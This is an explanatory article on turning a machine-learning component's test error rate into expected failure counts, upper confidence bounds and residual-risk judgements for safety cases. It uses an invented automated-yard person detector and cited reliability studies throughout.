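# From a learned component's measured error rate to expected failures and residual-risk monitoring

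## What the conversion is for and the ideas it needs

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, together with its fixed pre- and post-processing. A typical example is a neural network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images, together with the code that scales each image beforehand and filters the network's outputs afterwards. Developers test the component on inputs whose right answers they know and measure its error rate, which is the share of test inputs of a stated kind on which it gives a wrong output. Safety requirements limit how often a system may fail per use, per hour or per year. Converting an error rate into those units requires facts that accuracy tests don't measure, above all how often the system will need the component and what happens when the component is wrong.

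A detector that is 99.9% accurate goes wrong on one demand in a thousand, where a demand is one occasion on which the component must act correctly. Its owner can expect a failure about once in a thousand years if there is one demand a year, but one every day if there are a thousand demands a day. Engineers work to requirements at both ends of this range. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) cites the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, which had to achieve a probability of failure on demand (the chance of failing on one randomly occurring demand) of 10⁻³, the same as the detector's. For aircraft flight control, the paper cites 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A component that made one decision a second and got one in a thousand wrong would make 3.6 wrong decisions an hour. If each counted as a failure, its failure rate would be more than three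 billion times the aircraft limit.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how the target for Sizewell B's software was relaxed to 10⁻³. The original target was ten times stricter, and nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. A review of the whole plant's safety then found that 10⁻³ was enough, partly because the reactor also had a simpler protection system built in hardware, for which the engineers could make a stronger claim.

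Published safety arguments often leave the conversion out. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) examines safety cases for automated driving. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In one template the paper discusses, the top-level sample claim is that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, and a bottom-level sample claim is that an object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images containing them. The template has no argument for how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

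The answer also shapes the design. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, compares a learned model's uncertainty with the acceptable risk for the system around it, which requires both to be in the same unit. If the model's uncertainty is much larger, more rigorous engineering of the component will not be enough, and the designers need an independent safeguard elsewhere in the system to filter out its mistakes. If the two are of similar size, the model's mistakes and ordinary engineering faults both matter, and together they must stay within the accepted risk. If the model's uncertainty is much smaller, ordinary engineering faults dominate, and existing standards deal with those.

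In an invented example, a yard runs 200 automated vehicles. Each works 4,000 hours a year and meets a person in its path 0.5 times an hour. A learned detector looks for people in the camera images, and the vehicle brakes when the detector reports one. In testing, the detector missed 3 of 10,000 independent encounters, an error rate of 0.03%. Although this rate is low, it is not enough to decide whether people should walk in the yard.

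### From a wrong output to harm

Engineers in different fields use "error" and "failure" to mean different things. Delseny and colleagues warn that in dependability research an error is a faulty internal state that may lead to a failure, while in machine learning it is the difference between a model's function and the true one. It helps to distinguish four events.

In the yard, a wrong output is one camera image in which a person stands in the lane and the detector reports nobody. That alone may not matter, since the next image arrives a fraction of a second later. The component fails when it keeps missing the same person until the vehicle no longer has room to stop. The system is then in a hazardous state, because the vehicle is moving toward a person without braking. The person may still step aside, so harm occurs only if the vehicle hits and injures them.

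In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) distinguish wrong output from failure in much the same way. They treat an error as a wrong answer and a failure as the complete loss of the component's ability to perform its function as required. They add that the computer running the network may break down, a source of failure that accuracy tests leave out.

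The chain is easiest to see in an example from Salay and colleagues. A car waits to turn left at a junction. Over several frames (single camera images with their outputs), its detector misses an oncoming vehicle or misjudges that vehicle's position or speed, so the driving software treats the road as clear. The car begins its turn with the other vehicle too close. If the other driver cannot stop, they collide. Salay and colleagues therefore define the dangerous event as a pattern of errors over time in a particular driving situation. One pattern they use to illustrate the notation is a drive in which at least 30% of the frames contain a missed object within 20 metres of the car. Analysis and experiment have to establish which patterns cause a hazardous manoeuvre, since the same number of errors, spread differently, might cause none.

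ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, treats the probability of harm as depending on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the yard, these would be how often people are in a vehicle's path, how often a vehicle fails to brake for them, and how often they get clear or are hit only at low speed. An accuracy test provides evidence about only the second of these.

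### Misses and false alarms

A person detector can make two kinds of error. A false negative, or miss, occurs when a person is present but the detector reports nobody. A false positive, or false alarm, occurs when the detector reports a person who isn't there. A single accuracy figure combines the two and can hide a serious failure. If people appear in one image out of a thousand, a detector that never reports anyone is right on 99.9% of the images but misses every person.

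The two kinds of mistake usually have different consequences. For a traffic-light classifier, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats reading a red light as green as safety-critical, and the opposite mistake as a matter of performance. But false alarms can also be dangerous, as when a car brakes hard on a fast road for an obstacle that isn't there and causes a crash behind it. Salay and colleagues point out that either kind of mistake may be hazardous close to the vehicle and benign far away. Kaindl and Kramer therefore want separate limits on the two rates, within a stated range of inputs for which the model is competent.

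All 10,000 test encounters in the yard example included a person, so the 0.03% is a false-negative rate. The test doesn't measure how often the detector will stop a vehicle when no one is there. That matters if someone later tunes the detector to miss fewer people, because doing so usually causes more false alarms.

### Why a fixed model has a failure probability

Once a network is trained and frozen, it gives the same output every time it receives the same input, so it may seem odd to speak of its *chance* of failing. Bishop and colleagues recall that, about thirty years earlier, some software experts held that programs fail systematically and that probabilistic reliability was therefore meaningless.

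Littlewood replies that this confuses the fault with the failure. If a program fails on a certain input, it will fail on that input every time until somebody removes the fault, but nobody knows when such an input will next occur. The randomness comes from the people, weather and traffic around the system, so the program itself can be deterministic. Engineers still dispute whether software should be assigned a failure probability at all, but Littlewood's argument applies to a frozen network as much as to any other program.

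The probability has a simple formula. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, write it as a sum over every possible input x:

p = Σ w(x) · Op(x)

Here w(x) is 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and Op(x) is the probability that x is the next input to arrive. The sum is the total probability of the inputs the model gets wrong. For inputs that vary continuously, Dong and colleagues replace the sum with an integral.

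To keep the sum short, we assume that only five encounters are possible in the yard and that each produces exactly the same images every time it occurs. The shares below are also invented.

| Encounter | Detector | Share of encounters now | Share after a change of layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, daylight | finds | 0.7000 | 0.7000 |
| Walking, dusk | finds | 0.2000 | 0.2000 |
| Pushing a trolley | finds | 0.0997 | 0.0970 |
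| Crouching by a pallet | misses | 0.0002 | 0.0020 |
| Carrying a large board | misses | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

At present p is 0.0002 + 0.0001 = 0.0003. After the yard moves some pallets into the lanes, p is 0.0030. The detector then fails ten times as often, even though it has not changed.

Zhao and colleagues equate this sum with the probability of failure on demand, as the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 defines it, and treat each camera image as a demand. That is reasonable for a classifier when every answer counts. In the yard, a demand is a whole encounter, so x must represent the full sequence of images, and w(x) must be 1 only when the mistakes in that sequence together cause a failure. Applying the formula to single images would give the error rate per image, not the probability of failure per encounter.

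The sum also depends on every input having one right answer, which some inputs lack. Zhao and colleagues note that two people may label the same image differently, and no amount of training removes the error this causes.

Nobody can calculate the sum for a real detector, because nobody has the list of inputs it gets wrong. Testers estimate it by sampling inputs as they would occur in real use and counting the mistakes. Estimating adds a second uncertainty, which Bishop and colleagues distinguish from the first. The first, uncertainty in the world, would remain even if p were known exactly, because nobody could tell whether the next encounter would go wrong. The second, uncertainty in the assessment, comes from not knowing p. More testing reduces the second uncertainty but does not change p.

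### The conditions of use

The operational design domain states the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a driving system meant only for freeways, in daytime and good weather. The operational profile, Op(x) in the formula, is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. A domain may permit dusk even if nobody has recorded whether dusk makes up 2% of the encounters or 20%. The table above shows why these frequencies matter, since both columns could lie within the same domain.

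So a failure probability belongs to a component together with where and how it is used. Littlewood made this point about ordinary software, where an operating system's reliability can differ greatly from one site to another. The dependence can be worse for learned components. As the National Academies report explains, training tends to achieve low average error by giving up accuracy on rare cases, so the error rate rises if those cases become common. The report's example is a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used among military veterans or in a rural area.

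Keeping the system inside its domain can also fail. The freeway system would need to detect fog, and if it uses a learned component for that, the component will sometimes be wrong.

### Residual risk and the order of work

Some failures will remain whatever the designers do. The ISO/IEC guide defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and residual risk as the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place. It calls a risk tolerable if people accept it in a given context, based on society's current values. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe system can still carry some risk. The National Academies committee observes that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military use. In the yard, the residual risk is the chance of injury that remains with the detector, the brakes, any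 speed limits and staff training in place.

Proof would be a better basis than counting errors, but engineers can rarely get it for learned components because nobody knows how to specify formally, for example, what it means for an image to contain a car. Existing proof methods cover only narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing, as the National Academies report concludes.

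The work therefore starts from test results. The engineer defines what counts as a failure and calculates how many to expect, then puts an upper bound on the true failure rate, because a result of 3 misses in 10,000 may have been luck. The engineer then checks that the test data resemble real operation, and carries the result from the component up to the whole system before comparing it with the safety requirement. Run-time guards handle some of the remaining failures, and once the vehicles are in service, their operator has to track the failure rate and respond if it rises.

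## Defining the failure and calculating how many to expect

The expected number of failures is the chance of failing on a demand, times the demands per hour, times the hours of use. Most wrong answers come from the step before this calculation, which is defining what counts as a failure, what counts as a demand, and the period to count over. The test and the traffic count have to use the same definitions. If the yard's testers treat two people walking together as one encounter and the yard's traffic survey treats them as two, the result will be too high, even though both counts were accurate.

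### Choosing the failure and the demand

Colonoscopy shows how much a failure rate depends on the unit counted. A doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, and a learned detector draws a box around anything that looks like one. Troya, Sudarevic and colleagues (2023), in *Direct comparison of multiple computer-aided polyp detection systems*, ran 101 recorded examinations through several detectors. The older version of GI Genius, a commercial product, marked a polyp in only 50.6% of the frames that showed it, averaged over the polyps, so it failed about half the time when counted by frame. But it marked all 93 polyps in at least one frame, so it had no failures when counted by polyp.

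The newer version did better by frame, at 67.9%, but missed one polyp completely, although that polyp was in view for 10.2 seconds. So the update looks like a clear improvement in one unit and a slight step back in the other. (One polyp in 93 is far too little to rank the two versions.)

Which count to use depends on what the doctor needs. *A Review of the Technology, Training, and Assessment Methods* argues that if the aim is to reduce missed polyps, flagging each polyp once may be enough. It adds that detection matters most when the polyp has just come into view and the doctor has not yet seen it. By that standard the per-polyp score is generous, because it counts a box as a success even if the box appears after the doctor has noticed the polyp. The older version took 1.5 seconds on average to mark a polyp and the newer one 0.6 seconds, so a definition with a time limit could favour the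 newer one again.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the number of consecutive misses that cause a driving failure, using the example of a stopped car ahead. Software called a tracker keeps a record of objects the detector has already found, and it loses the stopped car only after nine consecutive misses. Five more misses, fourteen in all, lead to a crash.

Another approach is to ask whether the error changes what the vehicle does. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) counts a perception error as safety-relevant only if it reverses the driving software's judgement of whether the situation is safe. For a car following another, this happens when the perceived gap is longer than the required safe distance and the real gap is shorter. Suppose the safe distance is 40 metres and the real gap is 30. If the car perceives a gap of 35 metres,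 it still brakes, so the error doesn't count. An error that makes the gap seem 45 metres long does count, because the software then judges the situation safe.

The yard could use any of four units:

| Unit | One demand | A failure | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | One image with a person in the vehicle's path | The detector reports nobody in that image | Improving the detector |
| Encounter | One occasion when a person is in the vehicle's path | The detector does not report the person in time for the vehicle to stop | Estimating collision risk |
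| Decision | One choice between driving on and braking | The vehicle drives on when it should brake | Testing the detector and driving software together |
| Trip | One journey across the yard | The detector misses at least one encounter on the way | Reporting to the operator |

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. They count each run of the monitor as one demand, however many camera or laser readings it uses. If the monitor allows the movement, later recordings can show whether that was right. Interventions are harder to score because the car brakes, and no recording can show what would have happened if it hadn't. A safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary, so assessors have to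 reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, and the answer depends on their model.

The encounter is the best unit to count in the yard because it matches the event that can hurt someone, and people can count it both in a test and on site. The 3 misses in 10,000 are therefore encounters in which the detector did not report the person in time for the vehicle to stop. Testing whole encounters also avoids having to calculate how results from single frames combine into a miss.

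The operating period usually comes from the requirement. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) lists a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour for road vehicles and a British limit of 10⁻⁷ per year for reactor failures that could kill more than 100 people. It compares such limits with the error rate of good image classifiers, about 0.01 per image, which has no time period. For the yard, a vehicle-hour is convenient for comparing vehicles and a fleet-year for planning. The hours must be operating hours, because each vehicle works only 4,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, and using the calendar figure would more than double the result.

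### On-demand and continuous operation

Some safety functions act only on demand, when a particular event occurs, while others act continuously. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives anti-lock brakes and a chemical plant's protection system as examples of on-demand functions, and furnace burner control and aircraft fly-by-wire control as examples of continuous ones. If a continuous function fails, the failure itself creates the hazard unless something else intervenes.

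IEC 61508 classifies a system's mode of operation by how often demands occur. According to Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, a system is in low-demand mode if demands come no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as its proof tests, which are periodic checks for hidden faults. Systems with more frequent demands are in high-demand or continuous mode. Each yard vehicle has 2,000 encounters a year, far above the low-demand limit.

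The two modes have different measures because hardware fails differently in each. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, explain that a fault in a seldom-used system can stay hidden for a long time and does no harm until a demand arrives. Engineers therefore want the probability that the system is in a failed state when a demand arrives, averaged over the interval between tests. In a busy system, a dangerous fault may lead directly to a hazardous event, so they want to know how many faults occur per hour. Lundteigen and Rausand recommend the first measure for an emergency shutdown and the second for a railway function that controls the position of a switch. They also question the boundary of one demand a year and note that the low-demand measure can work for part of the high-demand range.

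A frozen network fits neither account exactly. A valve may seize in March and stay seized until somebody tests it in June. The detector instead fails because of the particular images it receives, so a monthly test on the same images would find nothing new to repair. The computer it runs on is ordinary hardware and does need such tests. A failure probability per demand is therefore a natural measure for the detector even when demands are frequent, and Salako and Muhammad likewise model safety decisions per decision. Multiplying this probability by the demand rate gives the hourly figure needed for a high-demand requirement.

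A learned component that steers the vehicle along its lane has no separate encounters to count, because every moment of driving depends on it. A tester would instead define an event, such as the vehicle crossing the edge of the lane, and divide the number of events by the hours driven, which gives a rate per hour directly.

### The expected number of failures

Let p be the failure probability per demand, r the number of demands per operating hour and t the number of operating hours. Then

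expected failures = p · r · t

We can score each demand 1 if the component fails on it and 0 if it doesn't. The average score for one demand is p, and the total number of failures is the sum of the scores. The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, so the expected number of failures in n demands is np. Since n is on average r · t, the expected total is p · r · t. The units are consistent, because failures per demand times demands per hour times hours gives failures.

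Lundteigen and Rausand use the same product when they calculate the frequency of hazardous events for a low-demand system as its average failure probability times the demand rate. For the yard, taking the measured 3 × 10⁻⁴ as exact for now although it rests on only three misses, it gives these results:

| | One vehicle | Fleet of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating hours a year | 4,000 | 800,000 vehicle-hours |
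| Encounters a year | 2,000 | 400,000 |
| Expected misses per hour | 0.00015 | 0.03, with all vehicles running |
| Expected misses a year | 0.6 | 120 |

A detector that finds 99.97% of people will miss about 120 a year across the fleet, or one every three days. Some of those people will step aside, so 120 is the expected number of misses, not injuries.

If different kinds of demand have different failure probabilities, the expected total is the sum of the formula's results for each kind. In the simplified table of five encounters, people crouching by a pallet account for 80 of the 120 misses and people carrying large boards for the other 40. After the layout change, the total would be 1,200.

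The expected number of misses is the same whichever unit is used, as long as both factors use it. If each trip lasts half an hour, it includes 0.25 encounters on average, so the chance of a miss on a trip is about 0.000075. A vehicle makes 8,000 such trips a year, so the expected number of misses per year is again 8,000 × 0.000075 = 0.6.

Oboril and colleagues split the product differently, multiplying the rate of perception errors per hour by the share of time in which an error would cause a collision. From drone recordings of German motorways, they estimate that share at 30.8% for cars driving at 80–100 km/h, 11.5% at 130–180 km/h, and 19.9% over all the speeds they studied. At the overall share, a car could make at most five severe misses per million hours if it is to average a million hours between severe collisions.

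Unlike the encounter formula, this version assumes that errors are no more common in dangerous situations than at other times. If heavy rain both hides the car ahead and makes drivers brake more often, errors and danger tend to occur together, and the product is too low. Splitting the calculation by speed, as Oboril and colleagues do, removes only the part of the problem that speed explains. A miss rate measured on encounters already applies to dangerous situations, provided the test encounters resemble real ones.

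The demand rate can depend on the system. Oboril and colleagues warn that they recorded human drivers, and that an automated car may get into dangerous situations more often or less often than human drivers do. In the yard, people may walk in front of vehicles more freely once they trust the vehicles to stop, and the rate of 0.5 an hour would then be out of date.

### The chance of at least one failure

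An operator may care less about the average than about whether a vehicle will get through the year without a miss. If the encounters are independent, the chance of no miss in one encounter is 1 − p, and in n encounters it is (1 − p)ⁿ. So

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9997²⁰⁰⁰, or 45.12%, for one vehicle. It is practically 100% for the whole fleet over a year, and about 21% for the fleet over one eight-hour shift with 800 encounters.

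When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. If m is the expected number of failures, np, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 − e⁻ᵐ. With m = 0.6 this also gives 45.12%. This is the Poisson approximation, in which the chance of exactly k failures is e⁻ᵐmᵏ/k!. For a single vehicle, the chance of no miss in a year is 54.9%, of one miss 32.9%, of two 9.9%, and of three or more 2.3%. In a typical year about 110 of the 200 vehicles would have no miss, and four or five would have at least three. Chance alone would produce those four or five, though a manager might suspect that their cameras were faulty.

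For rare failures, the expected number and the chance of at least one are almost equal. If the expected number, m, is 0.01, the chance of at least one is 0.00995. The gap widens as m grows, so the common practice of using the two interchangeably works only when m is small. Over two years, the expected number of misses per vehicle is 1.2, which cannot be a probability, and the chance of at least one is 70%.

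### When failures come together

The 45% depends on encounters being independent, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) holds that at least some doubt about independence is often justified. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, gives the usual defence of the assumption, which is that demands are rare and the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them. This is plainly false for neighbouring camera frames, which show nearly the same scene, so it is another reason to count encounters instead of frames. It is more plausible for encounters, which are two hours apart on average. But the same low sun may shine through the same gate every afternoon for a week, and the same worker may carry boards all day. All 200 vehicles also run the same network, so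 a scene that makes one fail will probably make the others fail.

Dependence between misses changes how they are distributed but not their expected number. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages whether or not the parts are related, so if p is right as an average over all encounters, the expected number for the fleet is still 120 misses a year. Suppose that misses always come in batches of ten, and that the batches occur independently. The expected number of batches per vehicle is then 0.06 a year. A vehicle's chance of having any miss in a year drops from 45% to about 6%, but each vehicle that has any will have at least ten.

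Batches of misses also make the fleet total less predictable. If misses are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of 120, about 11, so in most years the count would lie between 98 and 142. If they come in batches of ten, the standard deviation is about 35, and the count would usually lie between roughly 50 and 190. A rise from 60 misses one year to 170 the next would therefore not show that the detector has deteriorated.

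The expected number of misses, 0.6, is the same however the encounters are related, but the chance of at least one miss is not. That chance is at least 0.03%, the chance of a miss on a single encounter, and at most 60%, the expected number written as a percentage. Because this range is so wide, any report of the 45% should state that it assumes the encounters are independent.

Dependence also makes periods without failures less reassuring. Salako and Muhammad point out that when favourable conditions persist, a long run without failures can be quite likely even if the failure probability is above the limit. A vehicle whose detector misses nothing all summer may not have met the conditions in which the detector fails.

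### Mistakes in counting and dividing

A detector that processes ten frames a second and is wrong on 0.1% of them produces 36 wrong frames an hour. Those could be 36 isolated mistakes, each lasting a tenth of a second, or one person missed for 3.6 seconds. The count alone is therefore not enough to work out how many people the detector missed or how many accidents to expect.

In Oboril and colleagues' example, an academic detector had three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total, in 1.4 hours of recordings. They count each frame as a failure, which gives 12.1 failures an hour (the paper prints "errors/second", but 17 in 5,040 seconds is 12.1 an hour). Combined with the motorway data, this rate gives an average of 0.4 hours between severe collisions. Counting three failures instead of 17 would have given about 2.4 hours. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In their illustration,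 one 500-frame miss and 100 five-frame misses both give an error rate of 0.5 over 1,000 frames, although they are very different on the road.

The number of false alarms also depends on how they are defined and counted. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* summarises a study by Brand and colleagues (2022), who found an average of 101 false alarms per colonoscopy, most of them lasting only one or two frames. Ignoring alarms shorter than six frames would remove 85.5% of them, but thresholds above three frames already caused some real polyps to be missed. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that one of two polyp detectors produced five times as many false alarms as the other when counted by frame, but 2.5 times as many when counted by lesion. Both ratios are correct, but readers need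 to know the unit to use them.

The next mistake is to divide misses by all frames instead of by the frames that show a polyp. In Troya and colleagues' recordings, 8.61% of the frames showed a polyp. A detector that missed half of those frames would have a miss rate of 50%, but dividing by all frames would give 4.3%. Multiplying 4.3% by the number of frames showing a polyp would then underestimate the misses by a factor of almost 12.

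The same mistake does little harm when calculating false alarm rates. Troya and colleagues divide frames with false alarms by all frames, which gives 2.75% for the older GI Genius. Dividing by only the frames without polyps would give about 3.0%. *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy* found both methods in published studies and treated the difference as minor. That is reasonable when nearly all frames are without polyps, but dividing misses by all frames is dangerous.

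Accuracy on a class-balanced test set, in which half of the examples contain a person, also hides the miss rate. Suppose the yard's testers add 10,000 recordings of an empty path to the 10,000 encounters, and the detector raises a false alarm in 197 of them. With the 3 misses, it makes 200 mistakes in 20,000 recordings, so it is 99% accurate. A second detector that raises no false alarms but misses 200 people is also 99% accurate. Multiplying the 1% error rate by 400,000 encounters predicts 4,000 misses a year for each detector, but the correct expected numbers are 120 for the first and 8,000 for the second.

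The overall error rate is even more misleading with a more realistic mix of recordings. If one recording in a hundred contains a person, the first detector is wrong nearly a hundred times as often as the second, although the second misses 67 times as many people. The calculation of expected failures must therefore use the miss rate among encounters with people.

One can also use the chance of a miss per classification of any kind, as Salako and Muhammad do, if it is multiplied by the total number of classifications. In an illustrative log of theirs, a monitor runs 50,000 times and wrongly allows a movement twice, a rate of 0.00004 per run. Multiplying this rate by the number of dangerous situations alone would count their rarity twice.

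Finally, readers can mistake an average per vehicle for a fleet total. "Less than one miss a year" is true of each yard vehicle, with 0.6 expected misses, but false for the whole yard, with 120. If the operator buys another 200 vehicles and each still meets people at the same rate, the average stays at 0.6 while the yard's total rises to 240. A person who walks there every day is exposed to the whole fleet, so the average per vehicle is a poor measure of that person's risk.

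## Putting an upper bound on the measured rate

The figure of 120 misses a year is correct only if the measured rate is exact. But three misses is a small count, and another 10,000 encounters with the same detector could easily produce one miss or six. If the true rate were 6 × 10⁻⁴, twice the measured one, about 15% of tests this size would still show three misses or fewer, and the fleet would have 240 misses a year. The true rate could also be lower than the measured one, but a safety argument has to allow for it being higher. Testers therefore report an upper confidence bound, computed by a method that gives a value below the true rate only in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 5%.

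### The exact bound

The idea is to raise the assumed failure probability until a result as good as the observed one becomes surprising. Suppose a test has n independent demands, each with failure probability p, and k of them fail. The chance of k or fewer failures is

P(k or fewer) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i demands fail. This chance falls as p rises. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%. Statisticians call this the exact binomial or Clopper–Pearson bound. Statistical software finds it as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

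For the yard, the chance of three or fewer misses in 10,000 encounters is 65% at the measured rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, 15% at 6 × 10⁻⁴, 5% at 7.75 × 10⁻⁴ and 1% at 10⁻³. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance is 5%, 7.75 × 10⁻⁴, which is about 2.6 times the measured rate. At the upper bound, 400,000 encounters a year would produce about 310 misses instead of 120, or 1.55 per vehicle instead of 0.6. The 310 is a bound on the long-run yearly average, so the count in a single year could be higher.

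The Poisson approximation gives almost the same answer with less work. If m is the expected number of failures in the test, the bound for three failures solves

e⁻ᵐ (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6) = 0.05

The solution is m = 7.754, and dividing by 10,000 gives 7.754 × 10⁻⁴, against 7.752 × 10⁻⁴ from the exact method.

The bound falls below the true rate only when the tester sees a count so low that a count of that size or smaller had less than a 5% chance. Such counts occur in at most 5% of tests. The 95% therefore describes how often the method succeeds, not the probability that this particular detector's rate is below 7.75 × 10⁻⁴. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, stress that this classical confidence has a radically different meaning from Bayesian confidence, which is a probability about the rate, although people make decisions with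 both in much the same way.

Readers also need to know whether a quoted bound is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper end for the yard is higher, at 8.77 × 10⁻⁴, or 351 misses a year.

More testing brings the bound closer to the measured rate, as these invented results show:

| Test result | Measured rate | 95% upper bound | Fleet misses a year at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
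| 0 in 10,000 | 0 | 3.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 120 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.75 × 10⁻⁴ | 310 |
| 30 in 100,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.07 × 10⁻⁴ | 163 |
| 300 in 1,000,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.30 × 10⁻⁴ | 132 |

Even if the yard's test had recorded no misses, the upper bound would be 120 misses a year, the same number expected from the measured rate after three misses in the test.

### How many failure-free tests a target needs

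When a test of n independent demands has no failures, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains in the sum. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996, and the approximation is called the rule of three.

Solving for n instead gives the number of failure-free tests that a target rate p requires:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

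At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Engineers required a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand from Sizewell B's protection software. Demonstrating this takes about 3,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence or 4,600 at 99%, which is a feasible test. If the yard's operator will accept at most ten misses a year, the target is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, and the test needs 120,000 encounters without a miss at 95% confidence. The fleet has that many encounters in about three and a half months.

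A failure-free test also rejects many good components. A detector exactly at the target would have a 5% chance of passing the 120,000-encounter test, and one ten times better than the target would have a 74% chance. Testers can allow some failures if they run a longer test. The multiplier rises from 3 to 4.74 with one permitted failure, 6.30 with two and 7.75 with three. For the yard, permitting one miss would require 190,000 encounters, and the detector ten times better than the target would then have a 92% chance of passing.

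The testers have to set the number of encounters and the number of permitted misses before the test starts. If they add encounters after each miss until the result looks good enough, they give the detector several chances to pass, and the 5% no longer holds.

### Why testing cannot show very low rates

At a failure rate of λ per hour, the chance of running T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), so the required failure-free time is 3/λ hours. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour, this is 3 billion hours. One aircraft flying nonstop would need about 340,000 years, and the yard's fleet, which works 800,000 hours a year, would need 3,750 years.

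Butler and Finelli made this point with a slightly different calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a flight computer that is allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, so its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers should expect to wait more than a million years for a single failure with one computer on test, and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli also calculated that, to meet the requirement, a computer handling ten inputs a second can fail on no more than 2.8 in every 10¹⁵ inputs.

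Repairing faults as they appear doesn't remove the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one experimental program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to below 0.001 as its developers removed six bugs. To meet the aircraft requirement, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. This estimate relies on the generous assumption that the trend continues smoothly far beyond the data.

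Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why progress slows. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures, and removing one improves the program only a little. After 40 failures in their data from a command-and-control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They add that a bad repair could make a program worse by any amount. This matters for a neural network because retraining it to fix one miss can change its answers on unrelated inputs.

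Their best-known result concerns a system that has not failed at all. Suppose an assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats all values as equally plausible, and the system then runs for a time t₀ without failing. Bayes' theorem makes high rates less plausible, in proportion to e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving a further time t over the rates that remain gives

P(no failure in the next t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

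For t = t₀ this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure support only an even chance of another thousand without one. To be 95% sure of a failure-free period, the assessor needs a past failure-free record 19 times as long as that period.

A limit of 10⁻⁹ an hour is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that it corresponds to about a 10% chance of even one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But testing alone can't show that a system meets the limit. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also recognises this difficulty.

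Cheaper computing has helped where demands are rare and each test is quick. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system that receives one input a month, with 0.1 seconds of testing per input, needs only 16 days of expected test time for the same mission requirement. The yard's detector is similar, because testers can replay recorded encounters much faster than vehicles meet people. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation now makes very long tests possible, but argue that the main doubt then moves to the test equipment and the procedure for judging whether each output was right. They say the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can pay for, and they deny ever having set the fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand that others often attribute to them.

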